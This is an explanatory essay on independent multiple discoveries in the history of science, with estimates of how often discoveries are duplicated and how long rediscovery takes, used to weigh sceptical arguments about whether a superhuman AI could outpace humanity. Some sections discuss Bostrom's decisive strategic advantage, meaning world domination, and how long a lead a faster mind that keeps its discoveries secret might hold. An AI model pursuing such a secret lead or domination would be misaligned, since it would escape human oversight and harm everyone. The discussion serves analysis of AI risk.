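# Inevitable discoveries and the strategic value of reaching them early

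## What are multiple discoveries, and why do they matter to arguments about superhuman AI?

A multiple discovery, or *multiple*, is a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently. A *singleton* is one that only one person or team has made, so far as anyone knows. Sociologists and historians have collected multiples for over a century, mostly because they seem to bear on how much any one scientist or inventor matters. If three people were closing in on the same result, the world would presumably have had it without any one of them. This also matters to arguments about the future of artificial intelligence, because some people expect a *superhuman mind* to leave everyone else far behind. A superhuman mind is an AI system, or many copies of one, that does research much better or faster than the best humans.

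*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) opens with the usual example, the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent on February 14th, 1876, beating his competitor Elisha Gray to the patent office by a few hours. Bell's company and Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's invention, then spent millions of dollars on a legal fight that ended in Bell's favour in 1879. The jet engine is a clearer example, because Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain invented it independently in the 1930s, and both built engines that ran.

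Multiples don't have to happen so close together. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999), an encyclopedia entry, defines them as independent and "often" simultaneous. The sociologist Robert Merton, who gave multiples their short name, also counted cases where a scientist rediscovers something without knowing that someone else found it years before.

Singletons are harder to identify. In an online forum thread, *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, the opening post proposes Claude Shannon's information theory, arguing that the nearest earlier work was twenty years old and had none of the core ideas. But a comment points out that a singleton is hard to verify unless the field ignored it for a long time. Once colleagues notice a published discovery, anyone who was a year behind drops the problem, and historians may never learn that someone else was close.

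### Who has counted multiples

The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber wrote an influential paper touching on the subject in 1917. Five years later, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which contains the list that later writers nearly always cite. Most people say the list has about 150 cases, but Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed* gives the exact figure as 148. Ogburn and Thomas remarked that it could be longer. Merton returned to the subject in 1961 with 261 examples, by Potter's count. He also noticed that several people had arrived at the idea of multiple discovery independently. His partial list of them, in Merton (1963), *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, includes Macaulay, Comte, Engels, Einstein and Bukharin.

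Merton took all this as evidence that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. In his 1961 paper, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he went further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so that singletons are the cases that need special explanation. This claim is hard to refute, because a defender can describe almost any singleton as a multiple that early publication cut short.

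Lists of multiple discoveries, however long, also lack a total number of discoveries to compare the cases with. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy makes this criticism of the whole tradition, arguing that the compilers looked for multiples and never surveyed discoveries in general. Their lists therefore show that several people can have the same idea at once, but provide very little evidence of how often they do.

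Potter tried to estimate how often inventions have parallel efforts behind them. He took the roughly 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked into the history of each to see whether anyone else had been working on the same thing. For 105 of them, or 55 percent, he found some kind of parallel effort. For 72, or 38 percent, he found parallel successes or near-successes. The overall rate did not change much over the period, though successes and near-successes may have become rarer in the twentieth century. The rate also varied little between electrical, chemical, mechanical, electronic and medical inventions.

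The gap between 105 and 72 comes from what Potter was willing to call a multiple. He used three grades:

- **Descriptions.** Someone else had set out the same idea, with a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. When Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, it turned out that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent on a similar device in 1926. Lilienfeld probably never built one, and with the materials of his day he almost certainly could not have.
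- **Serious attempts.** Someone else had tried to make the thing, on roughly the right lines, and failed. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to synthesise ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts before Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch managed it.
- **Successes and near-successes.** Two or more parties had something that worked or came close, as with the jet engine, the light bulbs of Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, and the integrated circuits of Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce.

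Potter had a fair reason for including descriptions and failed attempts. He wanted to know whether somebody else would have made the invention if the actual inventor had not, and an earlier description of the right idea is some evidence of that. But it is weak evidence. Lilienfeld's patent shows that the idea of a transistor was available in 1926, yet nobody had a working device for another two decades. Descriptions are also easy to produce. People had described steam turbines for centuries before Charles Parsons built his in 1884, and a historian who searches back far enough will find a sketch of almost anything. The claim that "most" major inventions were multiples therefore depends on counting the looser grades, because the figure drops below half without those 33 cases.

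Even the 38 percent figure is uncertain, and it could be too high or too low. It is often doubtful that inventors worked independently. Thomas Hancock developed a process for vulcanising rubber in England, but apparently only after he had obtained and reverse-engineered a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Potter left out the clearly derivative cases he knew of but otherwise mostly trusted the historians, so he will have counted some copied inventions as independent. He also looked only at famous inventions. These tend to solve problems that many people wanted solved, and he suspects that this is part of why his rates are so much higher than the ones Clancy gathered. The figure could also be too low, because some of the 118 inventions without a second success may have had a runner-up who gave up on hearing that someone else had succeeded.

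The counts also leave out the time between discoveries. An invention counts as a multiple whether the second inventor was hours behind, as Gray was, or arrived a generation later with no connection to the first. Samuel Morse began work on his telegraph in 1832, apparently unaware that Francisco Salvá had proposed an electrical telegraph in 1804 and that Francis Ronalds had built one by 1816.

### The sceptic's argument

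From here it is a short way to a conclusion about AI. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Most important discoveries are multiples.
2. So each discoverer was replaceable: had this one not made the discovery, another would have.
3. So an exceptional mind adds little to what everyone else would have found anyway.
4. So a superhuman mind, which is only a more exceptional one, would not get far ahead of everyone else.

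This argument is a reconstruction. Several writers defend parts of it, but none of those discussed here makes the whole argument from multiple discoveries to AI.

The opening post of the forum thread on counterfactual discoveries argues that if someone else would have made a discovery shortly afterwards, the discoverer probably made little difference. This inference depends heavily on the delay being short. *Argument for a powerful AI being unlikely*, another forum post, comes closest to the full argument. It objects to the picture of a "lone hero inventor" and proposes that humankind as a whole makes inventions, as a network in which each brain takes in other people's ideas, alters them slightly and passes them on. In that model, a single very clever node has less to gain than one might suppose.

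François Chollet, the creator of the Keras machine-learning library, made a similar argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He wrote that exceptional intelligence does not by itself bring proportionally exceptional power over one's circumstances. In his view, most of our problem-solving ability lies outside our brains, in books, tools and institutions, and civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI and keep improving it at a roughly steady pace. As evidence he cited human geniuses, in remarks quoted by Mind Matters (2018). He said that a person with an IQ of 170 is no more likely to have a great impact in their field than a person with an IQ of 130, and that Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126 and James Watson 124. He added that few if any of the roughly 50,000 people alive with IQs of 170 or more will solve a problem a tenth as significant as the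 one Watson solved.

The last comparison is weaker than it looks, because fifty thousand people were only about one in 150,000 of the world's population when Chollet wrote. If just one of them produced a result of that size, everyone else would have to produce about 150,000 to match the rate per head.

The economist Robin Hanson disputes a different idea, that a single AI project could improve itself until it overtook the rest of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered this scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a response on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked how one small project could innovate faster than everybody else combined, given that everybody else is already trying. In his view, intelligence is a large collection of useful modules, and a system that was better across the board would need better versions of thousands of them, more than a project the size of the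 one that built nuclear weapons could produce. A project that kept its improvements secret would also forgo the income from selling them. Hanson mentions rediscovery only briefly. He spent nine years as an AI researcher and recalls the field "mostly rediscovering variations on what others found before", but he is talking about designs for AI systems and draws no general law from it. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* that lists fifteen reasons for doubt, including that "most research progress does not come from a few geniuses".

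Hanson grants that smarter machines may greatly raise the growth rate of the whole economy. What he finds implausible is that the growth should be so uneven. (He also thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities, which has aged badly, though his point about unevenness does not depend on it.)

Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology on his blog The Technium, reaches a related conclusion without using multiple discoveries. He coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, he argues that nobody can learn how a cell ages just by thinking about the existing literature; it requires experiments on living things, which take months or years however clever the experimenter is. A later version, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, adds that "IQ is overrated in science" and that persistence or imagination often succeeds where brilliance does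 not. Kelly still expects AI to speed up science, but he disagrees with people who expect the results overnight.

### Where the steps are weak

Merton supplied much of the evidence for the first step but would not have accepted the second. In his account, discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. We know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the problem and failed, so we cannot say how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. If few enough scientists work on the problem, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable, at least during a ...".

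He was equally critical of the idea that all but one of the co-discoverers were superfluous, which he called "logically air-tight and sociologically false". Scientists often publish findings that nobody notices until someone else rediscovers them. A result with two or three discoverers is more likely to be noticed and to influence later work.

The third step has a different flaw. Even if someone else could have made each of a scientist's discoveries, it does not follow that any one other person could have made all of them. Merton himself thought of a genius as doing the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists.

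Evidence about exceptional humans also may not apply to superhuman minds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, discusses this at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). It argues that Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's. All humans have nearly the same equipment, so the differences between them tell us little about what very different equipment could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee is no guide to whether humans can reach the Moon. The reply's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go from nothing in three days and became far stronger than any human player, although humans had been accumulating knowledge of the game for centuries.

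Go is a favourable example because a program can play millions of games against itself, whereas experiments on Kelly's cells have to wait for the cells to grow. Still, AlphaGo Zero shows that the best a human civilisation has managed at a task need not be near the limit, and the sceptic needs some reason why research should be different. *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a post on the computer-science blog Windows on Theory, agrees with parts of Chollet's essay but disagrees with him at about this point. It argues that simulating a population of average humans, with more people running at higher speed, would make scientific discovery go faster.

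### Leads and decisive advantages

The main reply to the sceptic is that although somebody would have made nearly every discovery eventually, this doesn't determine when each one is made. A mind that made a great many discoveries years before anyone else could use all of them in the meantime. By the time its rivals caught up, it might have gained power over them that their own discoveries would not undo.

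A *lead* is the time between one party reaching a result and its nearest rival having it, whether the rival rediscovers it or copies it. Copying counts because it can end a lead long before independent discovery would. Once Hancock had a piece of Goodyear's vulcanised rubber, he did not have to invent the material from scratch. The result must also be one its owner can use. Lilienfeld described a transistor on paper twenty-two years before Bell Labs built one, but this gave him no lead in working transistors.

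The other term, *decisive strategic advantage*, is Bostrom's, and means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A participant in an online reading group cites this definition from page 78 of his book in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). (Bostrom's "singleton", a single power that rules the world, is unrelated to singletons among discoveries.) An encyclopedia-style entry, *Decisive strategic advantage*, adds that the standard depends on the circumstances, since technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from later attacks as well as present ones.

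How much power a lead of a given length provides depends on the technology. A ten-year lead in stainless steel would have made somebody rich. A much shorter lead in a weapon that nobody could defend against might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, if they could build enough of the weapons before others caught up.

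## Is it a discovery's content that is inevitable, or its date?

The reply to the sceptic grants that somebody would have made nearly every discovery in the end, and denies that this settles when. Whether one can hold both positions depends on what "inevitable" means. People who write about multiples use the word for at least five claims:

1. Someone would have found the result eventually.
2. They would have found it in the same form.
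3. They would have found it in the same order, relative to other discoveries.
4. They would have found it at about the same time.
5. All of this would have happened whoever was searching.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. If every discovery had a fixed date, the order of discoveries would be fixed too. But discoveries that are bound to happen eventually could happen on any date and in almost any order.

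### Which of these a multiple supports

A multiple is good evidence that someone would eventually have made that particular discovery. Without Frank Whittle, the world would still have had Hans von Ohain's jet engine. The rediscovery of unpublished work is even better evidence, because later researchers could not have copied it. *Classics in Historiography of Science* repeats one of Merton's examples, the English scientist Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. This argument is harder to extend to discoveries in general, partly because nobody can list the ones that people could have made by now but haven't.

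In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) try to establish the general claim with citation data. They use the disruption index, D = (a − b) / (a + b + c), where *a* is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only the references. A high D means that later authors cite the new paper instead of the older work it built on. When several high-D papers displace the same older paper, Li and colleagues treat them as a multiple. From 12,564 influential papers from 1900 to 2020, they concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

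This test is loose because two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same result, and the second team may have read the first team's paper. Li and colleagues show that a high-D paper and the reference it displaces share a field label 62 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent by chance. But the labels are as broad as "Molecular Biology", so papers can share one without reporting the same discovery. Li and colleagues also leave the date open, writing that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape "how and when" breakthroughs happen.

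*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports that 64 of 80 physics papers its authors checked were simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of those 64, however, the same researchers had spread their findings over several publications, so only 34 were multiples in the usual sense.

The evidence is mixed on whether results would come in the same form. Li and colleagues discuss Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who both built on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems. Church's 1936 work used the lambda calculus, a notation for defining functions. Turing's, published in 1937, used an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each system can compute whatever the other can, but they look nothing alike, and Li and colleagues think Church's could easily have become dominant. In some other cases of multiple discovery, it is doubtful whether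 the discoverers found the same thing. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) raises this doubt about the conservation of energy, a standard entry in lists of such cases.

Sometimes a discovery does recur in exactly the same form. *Re-inventing Willis* lists mathematical results that people found repeatedly, and counts a rediscovery only if the later person used the same approach. One is the branching process, a model of a population in which each member leaves a random number of offspring. Its content hardly changed across a century of rediscovery. Bienaymé and Cournot found it in 1845–1847, Galton and Watson in 1873–1875, Fisher in 1922, and three Danish authors in 1929–1930. Several physicists and chemists followed, including Hawkins and Ulam in 1944.

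A single case of multiple discovery is almost no evidence about the order of discoveries, because it concerns only one result. Better evidence is that some discoveries depend on others. In the seventeenth century sailors badly needed a way to find their longitude at sea, and an accurate theory of the Moon's motion would have given them one. *Classics in Historiography of Science* points out that Newton could not have produced his lunar theory without the framework of the *Principia*, and that even then the theory was only as good as the available astronomical measurements. However urgent the need, the lunar theory could not have come before that framework. But two results that do not depend on each other could presumably have come in either order.

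### How many searchers it takes

A multiple also shows that a result did not depend on one particular person, but the result might still have depended on how many people were searching and how able they were. Merton had a practical reason to worry about this in 1963. Governments and funding agencies wanted to avoid "wasteful duplication" in research, and an American body, the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange, had the job of helping them. Merton thought these efforts might defeat their own purpose. He held that inevitability depended on conditions that were "still poorly identified", and one of them was presumably that enough people were trying.

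Merton could not say how many scientists would be enough, and admitted that he had barely formulated the question. But he distinguished routine problems, which are solved once a scientist works on them seriously, from basic ones, where funding only one team might mean that nobody finds the answer "at the time".

As an invented example, suppose that each scientist working on a problem has a 1 percent chance per year of solving it, independently of the others. With fifty scientists, the average wait is about two years, and the chance of a solution within five years is about 92 percent. With five scientists, the average wait is about twenty years, and the five-year chance falls to about 22 percent. Either group would almost certainly succeed within two centuries, but the smaller one would take about eighteen years longer on average.

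Scientists spread themselves unevenly across problems. If every discovery had the same number of independent searchers, each with a small chance of success, the number of discoverers per discovery would follow a Poisson distribution, in which large groups are very rare. Li and colleagues attribute this model to Merton. But in their own data and in three other collections (Merton's, a larger historical one, and one of protein structures), they found that a few discoveries had far more discoverers than the model predicts. They infer that multiple discoveries are not independent events. Uneven attention could produce the same pattern, though, if a few problems draw crowds and most draw hardly anyone. On either explanation, the number of people who made a famous discovery is a poor guide to how long a less popular problem would have gone unsolved.

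Merton applied similar reasoning to genius. He argued that other people would eventually rediscover whatever a genius had found, but that it would take many of them, and in this sense he called a genius the "functional equivalent" of many lesser scientists. He rejected the "false disjunction" between a heroic theory, which credits geniuses with all basic advances, and an environmental theory, which treats them as dispensable. *Classics in Historiography of Science* takes him to mean that geniuses speed up progress but are not indispensable.

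Merton's evidence was that great scientists tend to have been involved in many multiples. *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) reported that the physicist Lord Kelvin had a part in at least 32, and that it took thirty other men to contribute what he did. That figure doesn't measure Kelvin's speed, because it ignores how long before or after him the others made the same discoveries. It also leaves out anything that Kelvin alone discovered, and the other men presumably did plenty of work that he never touched.

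Merton also thought it mattered that one person had all these ideas together. Others had hit on much of what Freud proposed, but it took someone like Freud to focus psychologists' attention on it. Merton thought a body of ideas tends to take on a structure sooner when one person or group has most of it than when many people each have a little.

On this theory, a mind worth thousands of scientists could bring forward the dates of many discoveries, even if it found only what human scientists were going to find anyway. In the model above, adding the equivalent of 5,000 scientists to the original fifty would cut the average wait from two years to about a week. That is optimistic, because thousands of people can rarely divide up one problem so neatly, and Merton expected the last few searchers on a problem to make no appreciable difference. Even so, Kelvin's thirty understudies give the sceptic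 little support. They show that physics would have recovered from his absence, but he could still have been first thirty times.

### What an earlier date is worth

In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom describes making a discovery as bringing forward the date at which a piece of information becomes available. The value of the discovery is then the value of having the information earlier, which may be much less than the value of the information itself. If a drug saves a thousand lives a year, and a chemist finds it three years before anyone else would have, the chemist has saved three thousand lives, however many the drug goes on to save.

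Bostrom argues that having a result slightly sooner can be immensely valuable, most plausibly when someone uses it immediately, either for a practical purpose or as a foundation for more theory. If its only use is as a foundation, the further theory must itself be important and urgent. He illustrates this with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't do it. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, concludes that we should work on questions where the timing matters, such as AI safety, and leave timeless questions to successors who will probably be better equipped.

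Bostrom was advising people on what to work on, so he had in mind discoveries that everyone gets to use. Someone who publishes early brings the discovery forward for the whole world but gains very little lead. *Superintelligence 29* notes that the effects also spread, because whoever would have solved the problem later now does something else. To gain a lead, the finder has to keep rivals from learning of the discovery or be able to use it well before they can.

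Robin Hanson's view of simultaneous discovery follows from Bostrom's account when no time is saved. In his blog post *The Function of Prizes*, Hanson argues that if the purpose of prizes is to encourage discovery, neither of two simultaneous discoverers should get one. The contribution of each is "near zero", because progress would have been nearly the same without it. He calls independent simultaneous discovery "a waste, not a triumph". His example is the surprisingly simple proof of a theorem about prime numbers that Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found in 1949. They had used each other's work, so this is a poor example of independence, but Hanson's argument does not depend on it.

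This is right about each discoverer taken separately, but their joint contribution isn't simply the sum of the two. If Alexander Graham Bell had given up on the telephone, Elisha Gray would have been at the patent office within hours. If both had given up, the telephone would have had to wait for a third person, and nobody knows how long that would have taken. One of Hanson's readers similarly objected that luck partly determines how many people solve a problem, so cutting back effort until no problem is solved twice raises the risk that some won't be solved at all. Merton had made much the same complaint about the funding agencies.

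Hanson's argument also applies only to near ties. Someone who beats the nearest rival by ten years has contributed ten years.

### Whether near-simultaneity fixes the date

The sceptic can answer that the historical record does contain near ties. Three groups published the Higgs mechanism, which explains why certain elementary particles have mass, in 1964. Church and Turing published within about a year of each other. People had done without these ideas for thousands of years, so it would be an odd coincidence for several people to reach the same one at nearly the same time unless something had determined the date. If something did, a faster mind would get there only slightly before everyone else.

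Publication explains some of this coincidence. Because people stop searching for a result once it is published, the multiples that reach the lists will mostly have short gaps, whatever determined the date. Suppose there are 1,000 open problems, and researchers collectively have a 10 percent chance per year of solving each one. The average wait is about ten years. If news of a solution takes a year to reach everyone else working on the problem, second discoverers will turn up within that year for about 100 of the 1,000. A historian could then list 100 multiples, none with a gap of more than a year, even though the typical discovery could easily have come a decade earlier.

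Besides knowing that near ties happen, we need to know what share of all discoveries they make up, which we cannot work out from the traditional lists, and how long rediscovery takes when nobody has publicised the answer. Where publication failed to stop the search, the gaps could be long. In an extreme case, the branching process was first rediscovered 26 years after its original discovery, then again 47 years later.

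The near ties that remain have two main explanations, which imply different gains for a much faster searcher. The first is that a prerequisite has just arrived, such as an instrument, material, measurement or theorem without which nobody could have made the discovery, and several groups then get the result quickly. In this case, the faster searcher can gain no more than the delay between the prerequisite's arrival and the human discovery. If human groups need four months with a new instrument, a searcher that needs one day gains just under four months.

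The other explanation is that the discovery has been possible for some time and many people are searching for it, each with a small, steady chance of success. Near ties are then a matter of luck. Suppose human researchers have a 10 percent chance per year of solving a problem, and a new searcher joins who is a hundred times as productive as all of them combined. The average wait falls from about ten years to about five weeks. Because the chance of success is constant, people who have failed so far are no closer than when they began. If the faster searcher keeps the result secret, its lead over the humans will therefore last another ten years on average.

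That only works where human progress is slow. If so many people are searching that they have an even chance of success each month, near ties will be common, but the lead will be only a month or two. So under the steady-search explanation, the more common near ties are, the shorter the lead a faster mind could expect.

The prerequisite explanation looks better for the sceptic, but that depends largely on what the prerequisite is. If it is another discovery, the faster mind may be able to make it. If ten results each depend on the one before and each takes human researchers four months, a mind that needs a day for each would finish in ten days, while the humans would need more than three years. The faster mind would gain that lead without saving more than four months on any step. If the prerequisite is something like the lunar measurements that Newton needed, thinking faster does not produce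 it, because someone has to build the instruments and watch the Moon.

Near ties can also happen because many investigators turn to the same problem at once, which can be mistaken for the arrival of a prerequisite. In Merton's account, a discovery becomes inevitable only when the knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton thought that over short periods attention shifts mostly because work on one problem uncovers others, though a need outside science can also shift it.

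The rediscovery of Gregor Mendel's work may be an example of a discovery whose date was not inevitable. In 1900 three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, separately reported results like those Mendel had published in 1866 from his crosses of pea plants. Genetics could have begun before 1900, since the means to make the discovery had existed for at least 34 years, and the difference by 1900 was that more people were interested.

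Brannigan, in *The Reification of Mendel*, disputes that Mendel made the same discovery as the scientists of 1900. He argues that Mendel was investigating whether hybrids could give rise to new species, and that scientists in 1900 reinterpreted his paper in terms of their own work, partly because of disputes over priority and over how species vary. Historians have not settled the matter, and Mueller-Wille (2018) describes "passionate debates" about what exactly Mendel discovered. If Brannigan is right, 1900 may have been the earliest date for the discovery, but Mendel is then no longer an example of someone making it a generation early. Counting him as a co-discoverer means accepting that the date could have been very different.

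When the date of a discovery depends on when someone pays attention to the question, a faster searcher could gain decades by studying questions nobody else was asking. By Bostrom's condition, though, it would benefit only from the answers it could use. Hawkins and Ulam wanted the branching process in order to study nuclear chain reactions, and nobody in 1845 could have used it for that.

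## How soon would someone else have made the same discovery?

Independent discoveries of the same result have come anywhere from a few days to more than a thousand years apart. In the autumn of 1984, four groups of mathematicians announced the same formula for distinguishing knots, now known as the HOMFLY polynomial, to the same editors within a few days of each other. The editors gave up on deciding who was first. A reader recounts the episode in a comment on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog post *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?* (2011). At the other extreme, *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* mentions two theorems about solids of revolution that Pappus found around 300 AD and Paul Guldin found again in the early seventeenth century. Johannes Kepler classified the semiregular tilings, which cover a flat surface with a mixture of regular polygons,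 in 1619. The next three people to do so published in 1887, 1905 and 1907.

Knowing how common each length of gap is would help, but studies of multiple discoveries often count the people who made each discovery rather than the years between them, as Li and colleagues did.

Even with accurate dates, the gap between two discoveries depends on which dates we compare. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) describe two teams that independently worked out the structure of the same pair of linked proteins. The team at Leiden collected its experimental data in February 2012, seven months before the team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine was one week ahead of Leiden in finishing its structure and two months ahead in making it public.

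### Why the recorded gaps mislead

Recorded gaps are often too short, because publication stops most rivals from carrying on. It also changes the work of those who do carry on. Hill and Stein found that teams which had done their experiments but not finished the protein structure when a rival published it took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams whose rivals published later. They also tended to add more structures and write more about what the protein does, and were more likely to build on the winner's result. (Some of the delay may arise because slow teams are more likely to be halfway through when a rival publishes.) So we can't infer from a runner-up's finish date when it would have finished without the winner.

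Merton had another reason for thinking that publication hides multiples. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, he argued that scientists' concern with being first shows that apparent singletons would have been multiples if the first publication had not forestalled the others. Scientists hurry because they expect someone else to make the same discovery. This is fair evidence of what they believe, but they may be wrong. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely it was that a rival would publish first while their own paper was between submission and publication. The biologists estimated 27 percent, but records showed that it was about 3 percent.

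Gaps can also be misleadingly long, because the lists include people who saw something and did nothing with it. Ione notes that two men in Pennsylvania made X-ray pictures and filed them away six years before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and that someone made observations like Alexander Fleming's of penicillin about fifty years before he did. Nobody spent those fifty years trying to catch up, so the gap doesn't show how long a determined rival would have needed.

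In a similar case from mathematics, Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem in 1979 about groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Most of it later turned out to be in a book by Camille Jordan from 1870. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* quotes the mathematician Peter Cameron's suggestion that the theorem was of little use until mathematicians had classified all the basic finite groups. If he is right, the rediscovery took 109 years mostly because people had no reason to want the result.

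### How often two teams do the same work

A better approach is to start with all the research in a field, including the large majority that nobody duplicated, and measure how much of it had a second discoverer. Clancy gathers several studies that do roughly this.

The oldest estimate comes from a survey that the sociologist Warren Hagstrom published in 1974. In the spring of 1966 he asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. About 63 percent said this had happened at least once, and 16 percent said more than once. When he asked about their current project, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to it. Clancy assumes they were halfway through on average, and doubles that figure to get about 2.5 percent per project. This is consistent with the 63 percent, since a scientist with a 2.5 percent risk on each of forty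 projects has a 64 percent chance of losing at least one. The 2.5 percent may still be too low, because a scientist who had lost a race and dropped the work would probably have named another project as the current one.

The best data come from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require scientists to deposit each new structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the structure hidden until the paper appears, or for a year if it never does. The result is a nearly complete record of finished projects, including many that would otherwise have gone unrecorded because a rival published first. It also shows when two teams finished the same protein without seeing each other's results. In a 2020 version of their study, which Clancy cites, Hill and Stein found that 2.9 percent of proteins had more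 than one independent discoverer. In the published version, they count projects instead and find 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of 67,297 projects.

In 2020, Painter and colleagues searched papers on evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011 for technical terms that were new to the field and that later papers took up. Clancy reports that they found 3,488 such terms, and that 197 of them (5.6 percent) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers had the same author, so Clancy guesses that the true rate of independent discovery was closer to 2 or 3 percent. A shared new term is also weaker evidence than a shared protein, since two people can import the same term and use it for different purposes.

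Michaël Bikard's method finds pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite together in the same brackets. He identified 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. The rate would be about 0.04 percent if every paper had been eligible, but each paper needed at least five citations, and at least three papers citing both members of a pair had to be available in full. Nobody seems to know how many papers meet these conditions. The rate is about 0.4 percent if one in ten does, and nearly 4 percent if one in a hundred does. The method also misses cases where one of the two papers got nearly all the credit, as Hill and Stein point out.

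The figures for patents are much lower. Until 2013, American law awarded a patent to whoever had made the invention first, even if someone else had applied earlier. When two applications covered the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with the 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same years and gets a rate of simultaneous invention of 0.02 percent, even when every interference is counted as a real case.

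I would not read this as the rate at which inventors duplicate each other. Clancy's appendix gives a reason for doubt, using a different record, the patents that examiners cite when they reject a later application because its idea is not new. Of 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners cited about 14 percent in such rejections over the following decade. Many of the later applicants only had to narrow their claims, so Clancy estimates that at most 57 percent of the rejections ended the application. This leaves about 8 percent of patents reinvented in a decade, or 0.8 percent a year.

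The estimate could be far off in either direction, because inventors who find an existing patent never apply, and some who do apply have copied the earlier invention and disguised it badly.

### How long a dropped idea would wait

These figures mostly describe ties, in which two teams did the same work at the same time. To learn how replaceable a discoverer was, we need to know how long the world would have waited without them. Clancy estimates this by supposing that a project takes a year and that someone else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing the result in that year. The scientist then drops the project, and the chance stays the same in every later year. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance that nobody has found the result after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. On these assumptions, a typical abandoned idea has a 67 percent chance of staying unfound for twenty years if *p* is 2 percent,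 and a 54 percent chance if *p* is 3 percent.

The same formula gives the following for other rates and periods:

| Chance per year that someone finds it | Unfound after 5 years | Unfound after 10 years | Unfound after 20 years | Time until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 86 years |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 23 years |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 7 years |

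If someone makes a discovery and keeps it secret, the table also shows how long their lead would last, provided that nobody copies it.

Clancy thinks 2 to 3 percent a year is probably too high, because many projects take longer than a year. If the same risk is spread over two years, the chance that an idea stays undiscovered for twenty years rises to between 74 and 82 percent.

For proteins, though, the correction goes the other way. The 3 percent risk that Hill and Stein report covers only the wait between depositing a structure and releasing it, which is usually two to six months. That works out to about 6 percent a year if the wait is six months, or about 17 percent if it is two. If those rates continued, a protein structure would have a 3 to 30 percent chance of staying undiscovered for twenty years, well below Clancy's 54 percent. The chance would fall to 50 percent after roughly four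 to eleven years.

Structural biology may be unusually competitive, since everyone can see which proteins remain unsolved and each has one right answer. The chance of a rival making the same discovery may also be higher around the time a team finishes than in a typical later year, if the same thing prompted both teams to start. Even so, structural biology has the best data, and those data imply a much shorter wait for a second discovery than the headline calculation does. Hagstrom's figure doesn't need the same correction, because it covers whole projects.

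### Important problems have more people working on them

Some discoveries are much more likely than others to be made soon by someone else, because scientists crowd onto the problems they expect to matter. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested this by predicting how many citations each protein structure would earn, using only facts a scientist could have known before starting, such as how many papers already existed on the protein. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60 percent more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Teams also finished them more than two months faster and did lower-quality work.

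Clancy reports that the most popular group of similar proteins in Hill and Stein's data had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins with two independent discoverers received 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the rest. Hagstrom likewise found that highly cited scientists were more likely to have been beaten to a discovery, even after allowing for how much they published.

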